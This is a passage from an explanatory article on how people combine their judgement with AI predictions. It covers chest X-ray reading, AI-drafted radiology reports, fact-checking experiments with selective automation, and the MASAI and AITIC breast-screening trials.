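Odds are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which its output should multiply the odds. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would judge the strength of the AI's evidence given what they already knew. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own judgement. The researchers call this under-response "automation neglect". The model also fitted much better when it included a second error, the double-counting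 that Amin and colleagues describe, which can arise here because the AI and the radiologist read the same X-ray.

Suppose that 15 per cent of patients have a finding, about the rate in the experiment. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability of a finding at 30 per cent. The AI also predicts 30 per cent, based on the same shadow. The radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, so the estimate should stay at 30 per cent.

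A radiologist who treats the output as independent evidence will compare it with the usual 15 per cent. The odds are 0.43 at 30 per cent and 0.18 at 15 per cent, so the output seems to multiply the odds by about 2.4. At full weight, this would raise the radiologist's estimate to 51 per cent. With the weights from the experiment, the estimate rises to 37 per cent. The median radiologist treated a missed finding as about twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies recommending follow-up above roughly 33 per cent. The patient therefore gets an unnecessary follow-up because of an output that gave the radiologist no new information.

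Suppose instead that the AI's output is 5 per cent and the radiologist under-weights it, having overlooked all the evidence it rests on. The estimate should fall from 30 to 11 per cent, but with the experimental weights it falls only to 26. The radiologist wastes most of the information, but the estimate still moves in the right direction. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a person whose only error is to give the AI too little weight cannot, on average, decide worse with the aid than without it, although a person who double-counts shared evidence can.

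The researchers divided the readings according to what double-counting would do to them:

- In 25 per cent of readings, it would move the estimate in the right direction without overshooting. There, the aid reduced the distance from the expert standard by 0.095.
- In 52 per cent, it would move the estimate in the right direction but too far. The distance rose by 0.032.
- In the remaining 23 per cent, it would move the estimate in the wrong direction. The distance rose by 0.042.

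Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to about +0.002, which is almost exactly the flat average in the table.

The two errors partly offset each other. In the example of the shadow, giving the AI too little weight kept the estimate at 37 per cent instead of 51. A course that taught radiologists only to trust the AI more could therefore make their decisions worse on images where they and the AI rely on the same evidence. It would also need to teach them to consider what evidence the AI could have used that they had not.

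The evidence for double-counting is also stronger than the evidence that radiologists favour their own judgement. When the researchers first corrected each radiologist's estimates for general over- or under-confidence, the weights were nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading, but the model with double-counting still fitted far better than the alternatives. Experience does not reliably predict who benefits from the aid, according to earlier work that Agarwal and colleagues cite, but radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy tend to gain more.

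### Which images a person should read

If radiologists cannot make good use of the predictions, a hospital might get better results by giving each image either to a radiologist or to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best assignment for airspace opacity. For every level of the AI's output, they compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the AI, and chose the option with the lowest combined cost of errors and reading time. They priced a reading at $10, roughly what they had paid per patient, and treated the AI as free. Because nobody knows what a missed finding costs, they repeated the calculation for a range of values.

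If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, radiologists take over more of the uncertain cases, but even at very high costs they read only 51 per cent. In most of those, they should not see the AI's prediction. Seeing the prediction improved radiologists' readings when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but the AI alone did even better in those cases.

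Radiologists reading every image without the AI took 2.8 minutes per patient, and their errors were equivalent to about 12.4 missed findings per 100 cases. The assignment with the fewest errors uses selective automation. It is more accurate than this high-involvement approach and saves $4.90 of the $10 reading cost, or about 229 of 467 hours for 10,000 patients.

If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, those with the AI would handle a much larger share of cases once a missed finding cost more than $100. Even at $10,000, the AI would decide 21 per cent of cases alone, because a radiologist would reach the same answer.

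A hospital would probably save less than this calculation suggests, because the calculation covers one finding at a time and a radiologist normally checks a chest X-ray for many. If the AI rules out airspace opacity, someone still has to look for a broken rib, so the hospital saves the reading time only if the AI can assess everything the radiologist would check. The experiment also provides little evidence about letting the AI confirm disease on its own, because few patients had an AI output above 80 per cent. Radiologists might also read images differently if they knew they were getting only the difficult ones.

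Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued for a division of labour between radiologists and AI. They propose three arrangements, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. In the first, the AI prepares the case before the radiologist reads it. In the second, the radiologist reads first and the AI drafts the report. In the third, some cases go to the AI, some to radiologists and some to both. Only the third reduces the number of images radiologists read. Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

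### Newer systems and drafted reports

CheXpert outputs a list of probabilities, while many newer systems write a complete draft report. In some evaluations, these drafts come close to radiologists' reports. In one large chest X-ray study covered by the review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, evaluators accepted 70.5 per cent of the AI's reports and 73.3 per cent of the radiologists'. CheXpert was tested differently, so these figures cannot show how much better the newer systems are at diagnosis.

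AI drafts can save time even if they don't improve the diagnosis, because the radiologist no longer has to dictate the report from scratch. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied a system used at a group of 12 hospitals in the United States. They compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported with AI drafts and the same number that those radiologists had reported before using the drafts. The average time fell from 189 to 160 seconds, a saving of 29 seconds (15.5 per cent) with a margin of error of about 21 seconds. The radiologists' colleagues rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in accuracy. The study was not randomised, but similar radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no change in speed.

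Another study of AI drafts, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, found a far larger time saving. The median time to produce a chest X-ray report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal images, the same time Wagner's border guards had per traveller. A trained radiologist may be able to recognise a normal chest that quickly, but reading time alone does not show whether the radiologist assessed the image or just approved the draft.

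Some of the time hospitals save after introducing AI may come from other changes. Khoobi and Siepmann (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, had eight readers report X-rays in three ways. They took 88 seconds on average with free text, 37 with a structured form and 25 with a form that the AI had filled in. The form alone accounts for 51 of the 63 seconds saved. When the AI filled it in, readers made fewer eye movements across the X-ray (97 against 123), so they saved part of the remaining 12 seconds by looking at the image less.

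AI saves less time when radiologists still dictate or type everything themselves, and the saving depends on what the image contains. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* includes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI cut reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. Reading time fell only for images in which the AI found nothing and did not change for images with findings.

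| Study | Form of AI help | Seconds without AI | Seconds with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Probabilities | 154 | 160 | +4% |
| Huang and colleagues | Draft report | 189 | 160 | −15.5% |
| *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists* | Draft report | 120 (median) | 32 (median) | −73% |
| Khoobi and Siepmann | Pre-filled form | 37 | 25 | −32% |

The studies measured different tasks, so only the changes within each row are comparable. They show that an aid can save time even when humans stay highly involved, especially when it takes over the writing. A saving of 15.5 per cent is much less than the 49 per cent in Agarwal and colleagues' best assignment, and with the larger savings it is unclear how much assessment radiologists still do.

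A senior colleague's review can also use up the time that an AI draft saves. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a trial that randomly assigned 20 radiologists to work with or without AI drafts. An earlier account of the trial, *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), reports that the drafts improved junior radiologists' reports and saved them time on complex cases. But a senior radiologist still reviewed every report before its release, so the hospital still spent staff time on a second assessment.

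### Why people do not simply work faster

A worker with an aid has to decide whether to follow its advice and how long to think about it first. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, studied both decisions in a laboratory experiment. Roughly 400 participants served simulated customers and could follow an algorithm's recommendations. The researchers varied the quality of the algorithm and how quickly customers arrived.

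Participants with the better algorithm gave better recommendations than participants with no algorithm. But having an algorithm made participants faster only if it was the better one and the workload was high, although working faster would have benefited them in every condition. Many followed the advice only after taking time to deliberate. University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* describes this as a reluctance to use algorithmic advice to make fast decisions. If radiologists behave the same way, that would help explain why they moved towards CheXpert's predictions without saving any time.

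Participants with a good algorithm and a heavy workload became especially quick in the later rounds as they increasingly defaulted to its advice, so part of the time saved came from deliberating less.

Hospital records also show radiologists agreeing with an AI more often over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a US hospital system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. Radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots that the AI flagged in the first year and 12 per cent in the second. The records don't show why. Radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. The records show how often radiologists overrode the AI (d in the formula for the value of a review) but not how often they were right to do so (p).

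The number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, while the average time from order to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours and patient mortality was roughly unchanged. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI improved the workflow. But most of those 3.6 hours must be spent on scanning and waiting, and ten scans a month are a small part of a radiologist's work. The figures are equally compatible with faster reading and with a hospital assigning these scans to fewer radiologists.

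### How the radiology results compare with other fields

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis found that people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Wilson and colleagues note that it found gains in tasks where people create something and losses in tasks where they decide. Reporting an X-ray involves both, since the radiologist decides what the image shows and then writes it down. This may be why drafts saved time in the hospitals Huang and colleagues studied, while probabilities alone did not help in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

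The radiologists in the experiment did no better with the aid than without it, unlike the people in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis of generative AI. This may be because the radiologists were already skilled and the AI's evidence overlapped heavily with their own. Newer systems may increase that overlap. CheXpert used only the image, so radiologists who also had the clinical history had information it lacked. Huang and colleagues' system also received the reason for the examination and an earlier X-ray for comparison. The more of the patient's file an AI can use, the less a radiologist can add by reading the same file. Human assessment would then be most valuable when the radiologist can get new information, for example by calling the treating doctor.

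## Fact-checking: giving the confident cases to the machine

The assignment of X-rays that saved radiologists half their reading time was a calculation that nobody tested on new cases. Nikhil Agarwal and Alex Moehring, who worked on that study, have since run such a test with a simpler task. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people to classify statements as true or false with help from a language model. They measured how well people used the model's predictions, calculated which statements the model should decide alone, and tested the resulting policy on new participants. A revised version from August 2026 also estimates what would change with a newer model.

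### When the machine should decide

Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true. The method needs x to be calibrated, which means, for example, that 70 per cent of the statements rated 0.7 are true. An AI that decides alone answers "true" if x is above 0.5 and "false" if it is below, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), the larger of x and 1 − x. Let V(x) be the probability that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. To minimise errors, the AI should decide if V(x) is lower than max(x, 1 − x), and a person should decide otherwise.

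Suppose x is 0.97 and V(x) is 0.88. Out of 1,000 such statements, the AI gets 30 wrong and people get 120 wrong, so automating the checks prevents 90 errors and saves all the human work. If x is 0.60 and V(x) is 0.72, the AI gets 400 wrong and people get 280 wrong. Human review then prevents 120 errors, but it is worth the time only if V(x) exceeds max(x, 1 − x) by more than c/L, the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error.

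Someone who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its answer. Automation can therefore improve accuracy only where people misuse the AI's prediction, though it can save labour even where they don't.

### Where people did better than the AI

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each person judged 30 statements from FEVEROUS, a database of claims based on Wikipedia pages. One group of annotators wrote the claims and another labelled them true or false. About 65 per cent of the statements were true. Participants saw the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave of each statement being true, could follow a link to a Google search, and gave their own probability with a slider. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and their chance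 of winning another $20 rose with their accuracy. GPT-4o had no internet access, so participants could find evidence it lacked.

Participants classified 73.5 per cent of statements correctly. If they had copied the AI every time, they would have scored 73.3 per cent. These averages are nearly equal, but the results differed widely between cases. When the AI gave a probability of 0.5, participants were right 62 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the AI. When its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than the AI.

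Participants erred mainly by trusting their own research too much. Of the statements they rated certainly false, 29 per cent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting participants' distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice.

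An organisation might try to offset under-response by exaggerating the AI's confidence, for example by displaying 100 per cent whenever the true figure is at least 75. If people took the exaggerated numbers at face value, accuracy would reach an estimated 74.7 per cent. Once they learned what the numbers meant, it would fall to 73.3 per cent, slightly worse than if they saw the true probabilities, because they could not tell a fairly confident prediction from a very confident one.

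### Five policies compared

In September 2024, 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. The researchers had committed to the policies beforehand in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), an amendment to their registered plan.

Under three of the policies, people decided every statement. They saw either the AI's exact probability, a simplified signal with three possible values, or no prediction for the individual statement. The other two policies used selective automation, in which the AI decided some statements and left the rest to people. In one, the AI decided statements with a probability below 0.33 or above 0.69, and people saw its probability for each of the rest. In the other, the AI decided a wider range, below about 0.40 and above about 0.67, and people saw only the average probability for all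 the remaining statements.

| Policy | Share decided by the AI | Accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide all, no prediction | 0% | 68.9% | 48.3 |
| People decide all, three-value signal | 0% | 72.5% | 44.6 |
| People decide all, exact probability | 0% | 72.3% | 44.6 |
| Selective automation, no prediction | about 67% | 74.7% | 16.0 |
| Selective automation, exact probability | about 55% | 74.9% | 20.0 |
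| AI decides all (calculated) | 100% | 73.3% | 0 |

The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw. The paper does not report the share of statements automated when people see no prediction, so the 67 per cent is an estimate from its other figures.

Of the five policies, selective automation was the most accurate and saved the most labour. For 10,000 statements, people who saw the AI's probability and decided everything would need about 124 hours. Selective automation would need 56 hours if people saw the probability and 45 if they did not, and would make about 250 fewer errors. Compared with letting the AI decide everything, the 56 hours would prevent about 160 errors, or one for every 21 minutes of work.

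Showing people the AI's probability in the cases left to them raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The AI is unsure in these cases, and a probability near one half gives a person little information.

When people had to decide every case, seeing the AI's probability raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, because they also saw its confident predictions. The three-value signal worked equally well, so an organisation may not need to display exact numbers. An agency that must have a person decide every case should therefore show the prediction, but this would save less than 4 seconds per statement, and its staff would still be slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

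Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that a statistical formula combining the AI's probability with a person's answer in every case would be 75.3 per cent accurate, barely better than selective automation. Asking people about the confident cases as well would therefore have taken more than twice as much time and improved accuracy very little.

### Whether people perform the same under a new policy

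The calculation assumes that V(x) depends only on the probability a person sees, not on the policy that produced it. Participants who see 0.57 must be right equally often whether the AI gave 0.57 to that particular statement or 0.57 is its average for a group of statements. The assumption would fail if people found the same statements easy as the AI did. For example, a group of half obviously true and half obviously false statements has an average probability of 0.5, but people would classify nearly all of them correctly.

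To test the assumption, Agarwal and colleagues used V(x) from the July participants to predict accuracy in September. Their predictions were within 0.2 points for both versions of selective automation. But when people decided every case, accuracy was 1.6 points higher than predicted if they didn't see the AI's probability and 1.2 points lower if they did. A joint test rejects the hypothesis that all the predictions were exactly right (p = 0.01). Accuracy without the AI's probability was probably higher than predicted because statements on which the AI is confident are also slightly easier for people.

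The three-value signal was a harder test because it showed participants a different number from the one the AI had given the statement. For statements in the "probably false" and "probably true" groups, V(x) predicted accuracies of 73 and 79 per cent, and participants achieved 73 and 78. A method that ignored people's response to the signal would have predicted 61 and 74. The assumption is therefore not exactly true, but it was accurate enough to choose the right policy for this task.

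It may be less accurate where automation leaves people with a lopsided mix of cases. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) examined systems that learn when to hand a case to a person. In one set of chest X-rays, about 3 per cent of the training images showed the condition. Three such systems handed over between 38 and 48 per cent of the positive cases, but only about a tenth of all images. A person working with such a system therefore sees a much higher share of positive cases than the hospital does.

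Pesenti and colleagues then had 226 people sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Participants who received mostly one type, whichever it was, made more mistakes on that type than participants who received a balanced mix. The researchers tentatively suggest that people expect a mixture of answers and start doubting themselves after giving the same one many times, as students do in a multiple-choice exam when the correct answer is always B. Agarwal and colleagues' participants knew the average probability for the statements they received, which may have protected them from this error. An agency could likewise tell its staff what mix of cases to expect.

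### Whether people try less when the AI is good

Economists call it effort crowd-out when people work less because a machine is also working on the task. Athey and colleagues' model, in which a worker puts in less effort as the AI gets better, shows how this can make an imperfect AI worse than none. Suppose the worker's preferred option is worth 80 per cent as much to the employer as the best one. Without an AI, the worker makes a full effort and the employer gets 0.80. If an AI with the final say finds the best option half the time, the worker's effort also falls by half. The employer then gets

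0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.70.

The AI succeeds in half the cases, but in the other half the worker now finds an answer only half the time. With these numbers, the AI must succeed more than 75 per cent of the time for the employer to gain from it. If the worker has the final say, the employer might even choose an AI whose suggestions the worker dislikes, so that the worker tries harder to avoid them.

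The effect in the fact-checking experiment was much smaller. When people decided every case, seeing the AI's probability cut their time by 3.7 seconds per statement, or 8 per cent. The share of statements for which they looked up outside sources fell from 69 to 63 per cent. They saved most of this effort on statements where the AI was confident, which can be sensible because the AI is probably right about those.

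Agarwal and colleagues estimate that reduced effort made participants' own information less reliable mainly for statements the AI rated below 0.25. For those statements, the chance that this information alone would lead to the right answer fell by 2.7 points. Across all statements it fell by only 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Selective automation avoids most of the problem because people no longer see the cases where they would be most tempted to reduce their effort.

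The result may not carry over to paid staff. Agarwal and colleagues cite a field experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters who received more precise AI assessments reduced their effort by nearly 40 per cent and were less accurate than recruiters with a weaker AI. The fact-checkers earned money for every correct answer and learned after each statement whether it was true. An official who reads thousands of files without finding out which decisions were wrong has less reason to keep checking.

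### What a better AI changes

GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment took place. Agarwal and colleagues later gave 5,000 of the statements to GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, and let it search the web. They combined the new model's probabilities with V(x) from the July 2024 participants to estimate how each policy would perform, without running the experiment again.

| Estimate for 5,000 statements | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
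|---|---|---|
| AI decides all | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide all and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Selective automation, people see the probability | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share left to people under selective automation | 45.5% | 13.9% |

People would still receive about one statement in seven, but the gain over full automation would shrink from 2.3 points to 0.4. Most of the statements left to them lie near the edge of the range in which people do better than the machine, so people's advantage on them is small. For every 10,000 statements in the whole set, people would spend 17 hours checking their share, at about 44 seconds each, and would prevent roughly 40 errors.

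The improvement also makes high human involvement worse for accuracy. With GPT-4o, people who saw the AI's prediction and decided every case themselves were an estimated 0.8 points more accurate than the AI alone. With the newer model, they would be 3.4 points less accurate than the AI alone, because they would override more correct answers.

Even 0.4 points may overstate how much people would help. The participants did well on GPT-4o's uncertain cases partly because they could search the web and it could not. If GPT-5.6 Sol has searched the web and is still unsure, a person with the same search engine will probably struggle too. Some of its apparent mistakes also came from problems in the database. The researchers checked 20 statements on which the model disagreed with the official label and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

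### Finding the cases in which a person helps

To benefit from knowledge that people have and the AI lacks, an organisation has to find the cases where that knowledge matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used an AI's confidence to find them. The AI searched the web to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models and was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for the majority vote of several lay raters. On the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, however, the raters were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI only 60.5 per cent. Leaving those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

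That is about 30 fewer errors. With an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence and each rater completing 14 to 25 an hour, the work would take roughly 60 to 110 hours, or two to three and a half hours per error avoided. Majority votes make people more accurate, but they take more labour because several people have to rate each sentence.

Jain and colleagues also found that seeing the AI's evidence helped raters more than seeing a probability. Raters who saw the AI's search results and quotations from its sources got 73.3 per cent of the difficult sentences right, compared with 69.3 per cent for raters who worked unaided at the same time. Raters who saw the AI's verdict and its confidence did not improve significantly, because they tended to follow the verdict when it was wrong, a form of automation bias. A quotation can give a person new information even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion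 from it, which may be why assistance helped more here than in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

Overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent with majority votes from raters who saw the evidence. Part of that gain may reflect practice, since many raters had done the task before. In a later round, when unaided raters had become much better, the evidence no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. An organisation would therefore need to measure V(x) again as its staff gain experience.

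Confidence scores do not always identify the right cases to give to the machine. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same approach with GPT-5-mini on questions that ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. The AI scored 68.9 per cent, and the majority vote of lay participants scored 49.9. The best way of dividing the questions between them scored 69.3, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

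The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, and the AI's confidence was not a good guide to which questions these were. On the deception tasks, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Calibration alone does not solve this problem, because an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time and reports 70 per cent confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated but gives no reason to send one case to a person rather than another.

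People can also choose which cases to give the machine. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, asked 240 online workers to write keyword rules that determined when an AI's verdict on a toxic comment should stand. Because people only write the rules, their work does not grow with the number of comments. The rules made the AI's verdicts more reliable. If the AI had learned from comments on the same site, the combination beat both the AI alone and ordinary keyword filters. With an AI trained on different data, the rules still helped, but the filters did better.

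If users decide which cases to hand over, the AI with the highest overall accuracy may not be the best one to give them. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) use the example of an AI that books flights. If people always book their own business trips, the designer should train the AI for personal travel, even if that makes it worse at business trips. Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best AI to delegate to is computationally hard in general, but they identify several types of problem in which it is feasible.

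V(x) is easy to estimate in fact-checking because the database supplies the answers, whereas an agency that decides who gets a benefit has to pay experts to establish them. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a method for approving an automation rule after a limited number of expert checks, and notes that fewer checks may be enough if an organisation accepts less than the maximum safe level of automation. If experts check 300 randomly chosen automated decisions and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. If they find even one error, they would have to check more decisions to be as confident.

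Agarwal and colleagues' participants were also laypeople judging politically neutral statements, and their wrong answers affected only themselves. Nobody could appeal, and no official had to justify a decision. V(x) measures only how often a person is right, so it leaves out any value people place on a human hearing their case. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), a technical paper on systems that hand cases to experts, lists unclear accountability among the risks when a model and a person share a decision. An agency that uses selective automation has to name someone who is accountable for the confident cases that no official reviewed.

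## Breast-cancer screening in Sweden: replacing part of the second reading

When humans stay highly involved in a decision, an algorithm normally cannot replace any of their work. Breast screening is an exception, because most European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). If either radiologist suspects cancer, colleagues usually discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. The second reading catches some cancers that the first misses, but it almost always confirms that a normal mammogram is normal. An algorithm could therefore replace many second readings while a radiologist still fully assessed every case.

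### How the trial divided the readings

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested using AI to replace part of the second reading at four sites in south-west Sweden (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading without AI or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

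The radiologists also saw the AI's risk score, both in their worklist and beside the image. For scores of 8 and above, the system marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the image without them. They were also told to recall every woman in roughly the top 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

They recalled only 38.9 per cent of that top group, overriding the AI in about 400 of 655 cases. Recalling the whole group would have raised total recalls by more than a third.

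### The arithmetic of double reading

Standard screening takes two readings per examination. If two radiologists read a share s of the examinations and one radiologist reads the rest, the average is 2s + (1 − s), or 1 + s. The number of readings therefore falls by

(2 − (1 + s)) / 2 = (1 − s)/2.

If 12 per cent of examinations get a second reading (s = 0.12), the number of readings falls by 44 per cent, as the trial reported. If none do (s = 0), it falls by 50 per cent, which is the largest reduction possible with any algorithm while a radiologist reads every examination.

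The actual share of examinations with two readers was smaller than 0.12. 7.2 per cent scored 10, and another 0.7 per cent went to two readers because the software produced no score. With that share, the formula gives 46 per cent. The AI did not reduce the number of consensus meetings (2,023 in the AI group and 1,958 in the other), which explains the difference. The published totals fit almost exactly if each meeting counts as two readings.

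MASAI counted the readings saved but did not measure the time they would have taken. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) found in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* that a reading in Norway took 41 seconds on average, and they allowed a full minute in their calculations. At one minute each, the 9,200 readings saved per 10,000 women in MASAI would take 153 hours. The time saved would be smaller if radiologists took longer over images that nobody else was going to read.

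Disagreements between the AI and the first reader can also use up some of the time saved. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* examined the use of AI in place of the second reader at two centres. Readings fell by 46 per cent, but cases needing arbitration rose by 53 per cent. The estimated time saving was 40 per cent, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

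### Cancers found and cancers missed

| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
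| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening detected 29 per cent more cancers in the AI group, with almost the same number of false alarms. Pathologists confirmed the cancers from tissue samples, so these results, unlike those of the chest X-ray experiment, don't depend on a panel's opinion.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's final screening. Readers missed some that were visible on the mammogram, while others grew later. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that readers could have spotted 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers. By that estimate, perfect reading would have caught only 19 to 28 of the standard group's 93 interval cancers at screening.

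*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results in *The Lancet* in January. It used a non-inferiority test to check whether the data ruled out an interval-cancer rate more than 20 per cent higher with AI support, a margin set beforehand. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates therefore had to stay below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

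AI-supported screening therefore passed narrowly. For every 93 interval cancers under standard reading, the data are compatible with anything from 33 fewer to 17 more with AI support. The 12 per cent reduction described in the press coverage could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The trial gives good evidence that Swedish radiologists could drop nearly half the readings without a large rise in interval cancers, but only weak evidence that interval cancers fell.

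The higher sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031) but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, yet the totals were 420 with AI and 355 without. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers.

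Apart from chance, the other 65 must be cancers that standard screening would have found in a later round or that would never have caused symptoms. Finding cancers that would never have caused symptoms is overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment that does the woman no good. In situ cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade (100 against 67). If the AI mostly brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers in the next screening round.

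### Assistance and reallocation

Unlike in the standard group, most examinations in the AI group had one reading instead of two, and the readers could see the AI's scores and marks. The trial measured only the combined effect of these two changes.

The extra detections probably came mostly from the assistance, since removing a second reader does not by itself reveal a cancer. But a radiologist who knows that nobody else will read the image may also look more carefully. The missing second readings may have caused some cancers to be missed, a loss that the assistance more than made up for. To separate these effects, a trial would need two more groups: one in which two radiologists read every examination with the AI's output, and one in which the AI's output determines how many radiologists read an examination but is not shown to them.

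Earlier studies offer some indirect evidence that assisting radiologists matters a great deal, although the studies also used different software. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study that kept both readers and showed them the AI's output. Detection on ordinary mammograms was 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 5.7 in a matched group from earlier years. In two other studies, from Sweden and Hungary, the AI worked alongside a single radiologist more as an extra reader than as an assistant, and detection rose by only 4 to 5 per cent over double reading.

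The MASAI researchers wanted the scores to influence the readers. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was likely. This works only if the scores are accurate. If the AI gives a low score to an image that shows cancer, only one radiologist reads it, after seeing a score that suggests cancer is unlikely.

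The gain also grew during the trial, from 20 per cent more cancers found among the first 80,000 women to 29 per cent more overall. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists became used to the AI and trusted it more.

### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

To save more than half of the readings, a programme has to leave some examinations without a human reader. If no radiologist reads a share u of examinations, two read a share s and one reads the rest, the programme saves a fraction (1 + u − s)/2 of the readings.

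The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested such a design with the same version of Transpara. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the AI classified examinations with scores of 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the others with its support. This is selective automation of normal results only, since the AI could not recall a woman by itself. Each of the 31,301 women's examinations also went through standard double reading, so no woman's care depended on the AI alone.

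The AI cleared 19,917 examinations, and readings fell by 63.6 per cent. The AI strategy found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for standard reading, but it also raised the recall rate from 4.8 to 5.5 per cent. This relative increase of almost 15 per cent failed the trial's non-inferiority test, which had a margin of 5 per cent.

Standard reading found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, and the AI had cleared 11 of those women. Nine of the 11 had undergone tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast from several X-rays. At a minute per reading, having two radiologists read all the cleared examinations would take about 664 hours, or 60 hours for each of the 11 cancers. This is an underestimate because tomosynthesis takes longer to read. A programme might well consider 60 hours of reading worthwhile to find one cancer, but it might find more cancers by using those hours elsewhere.

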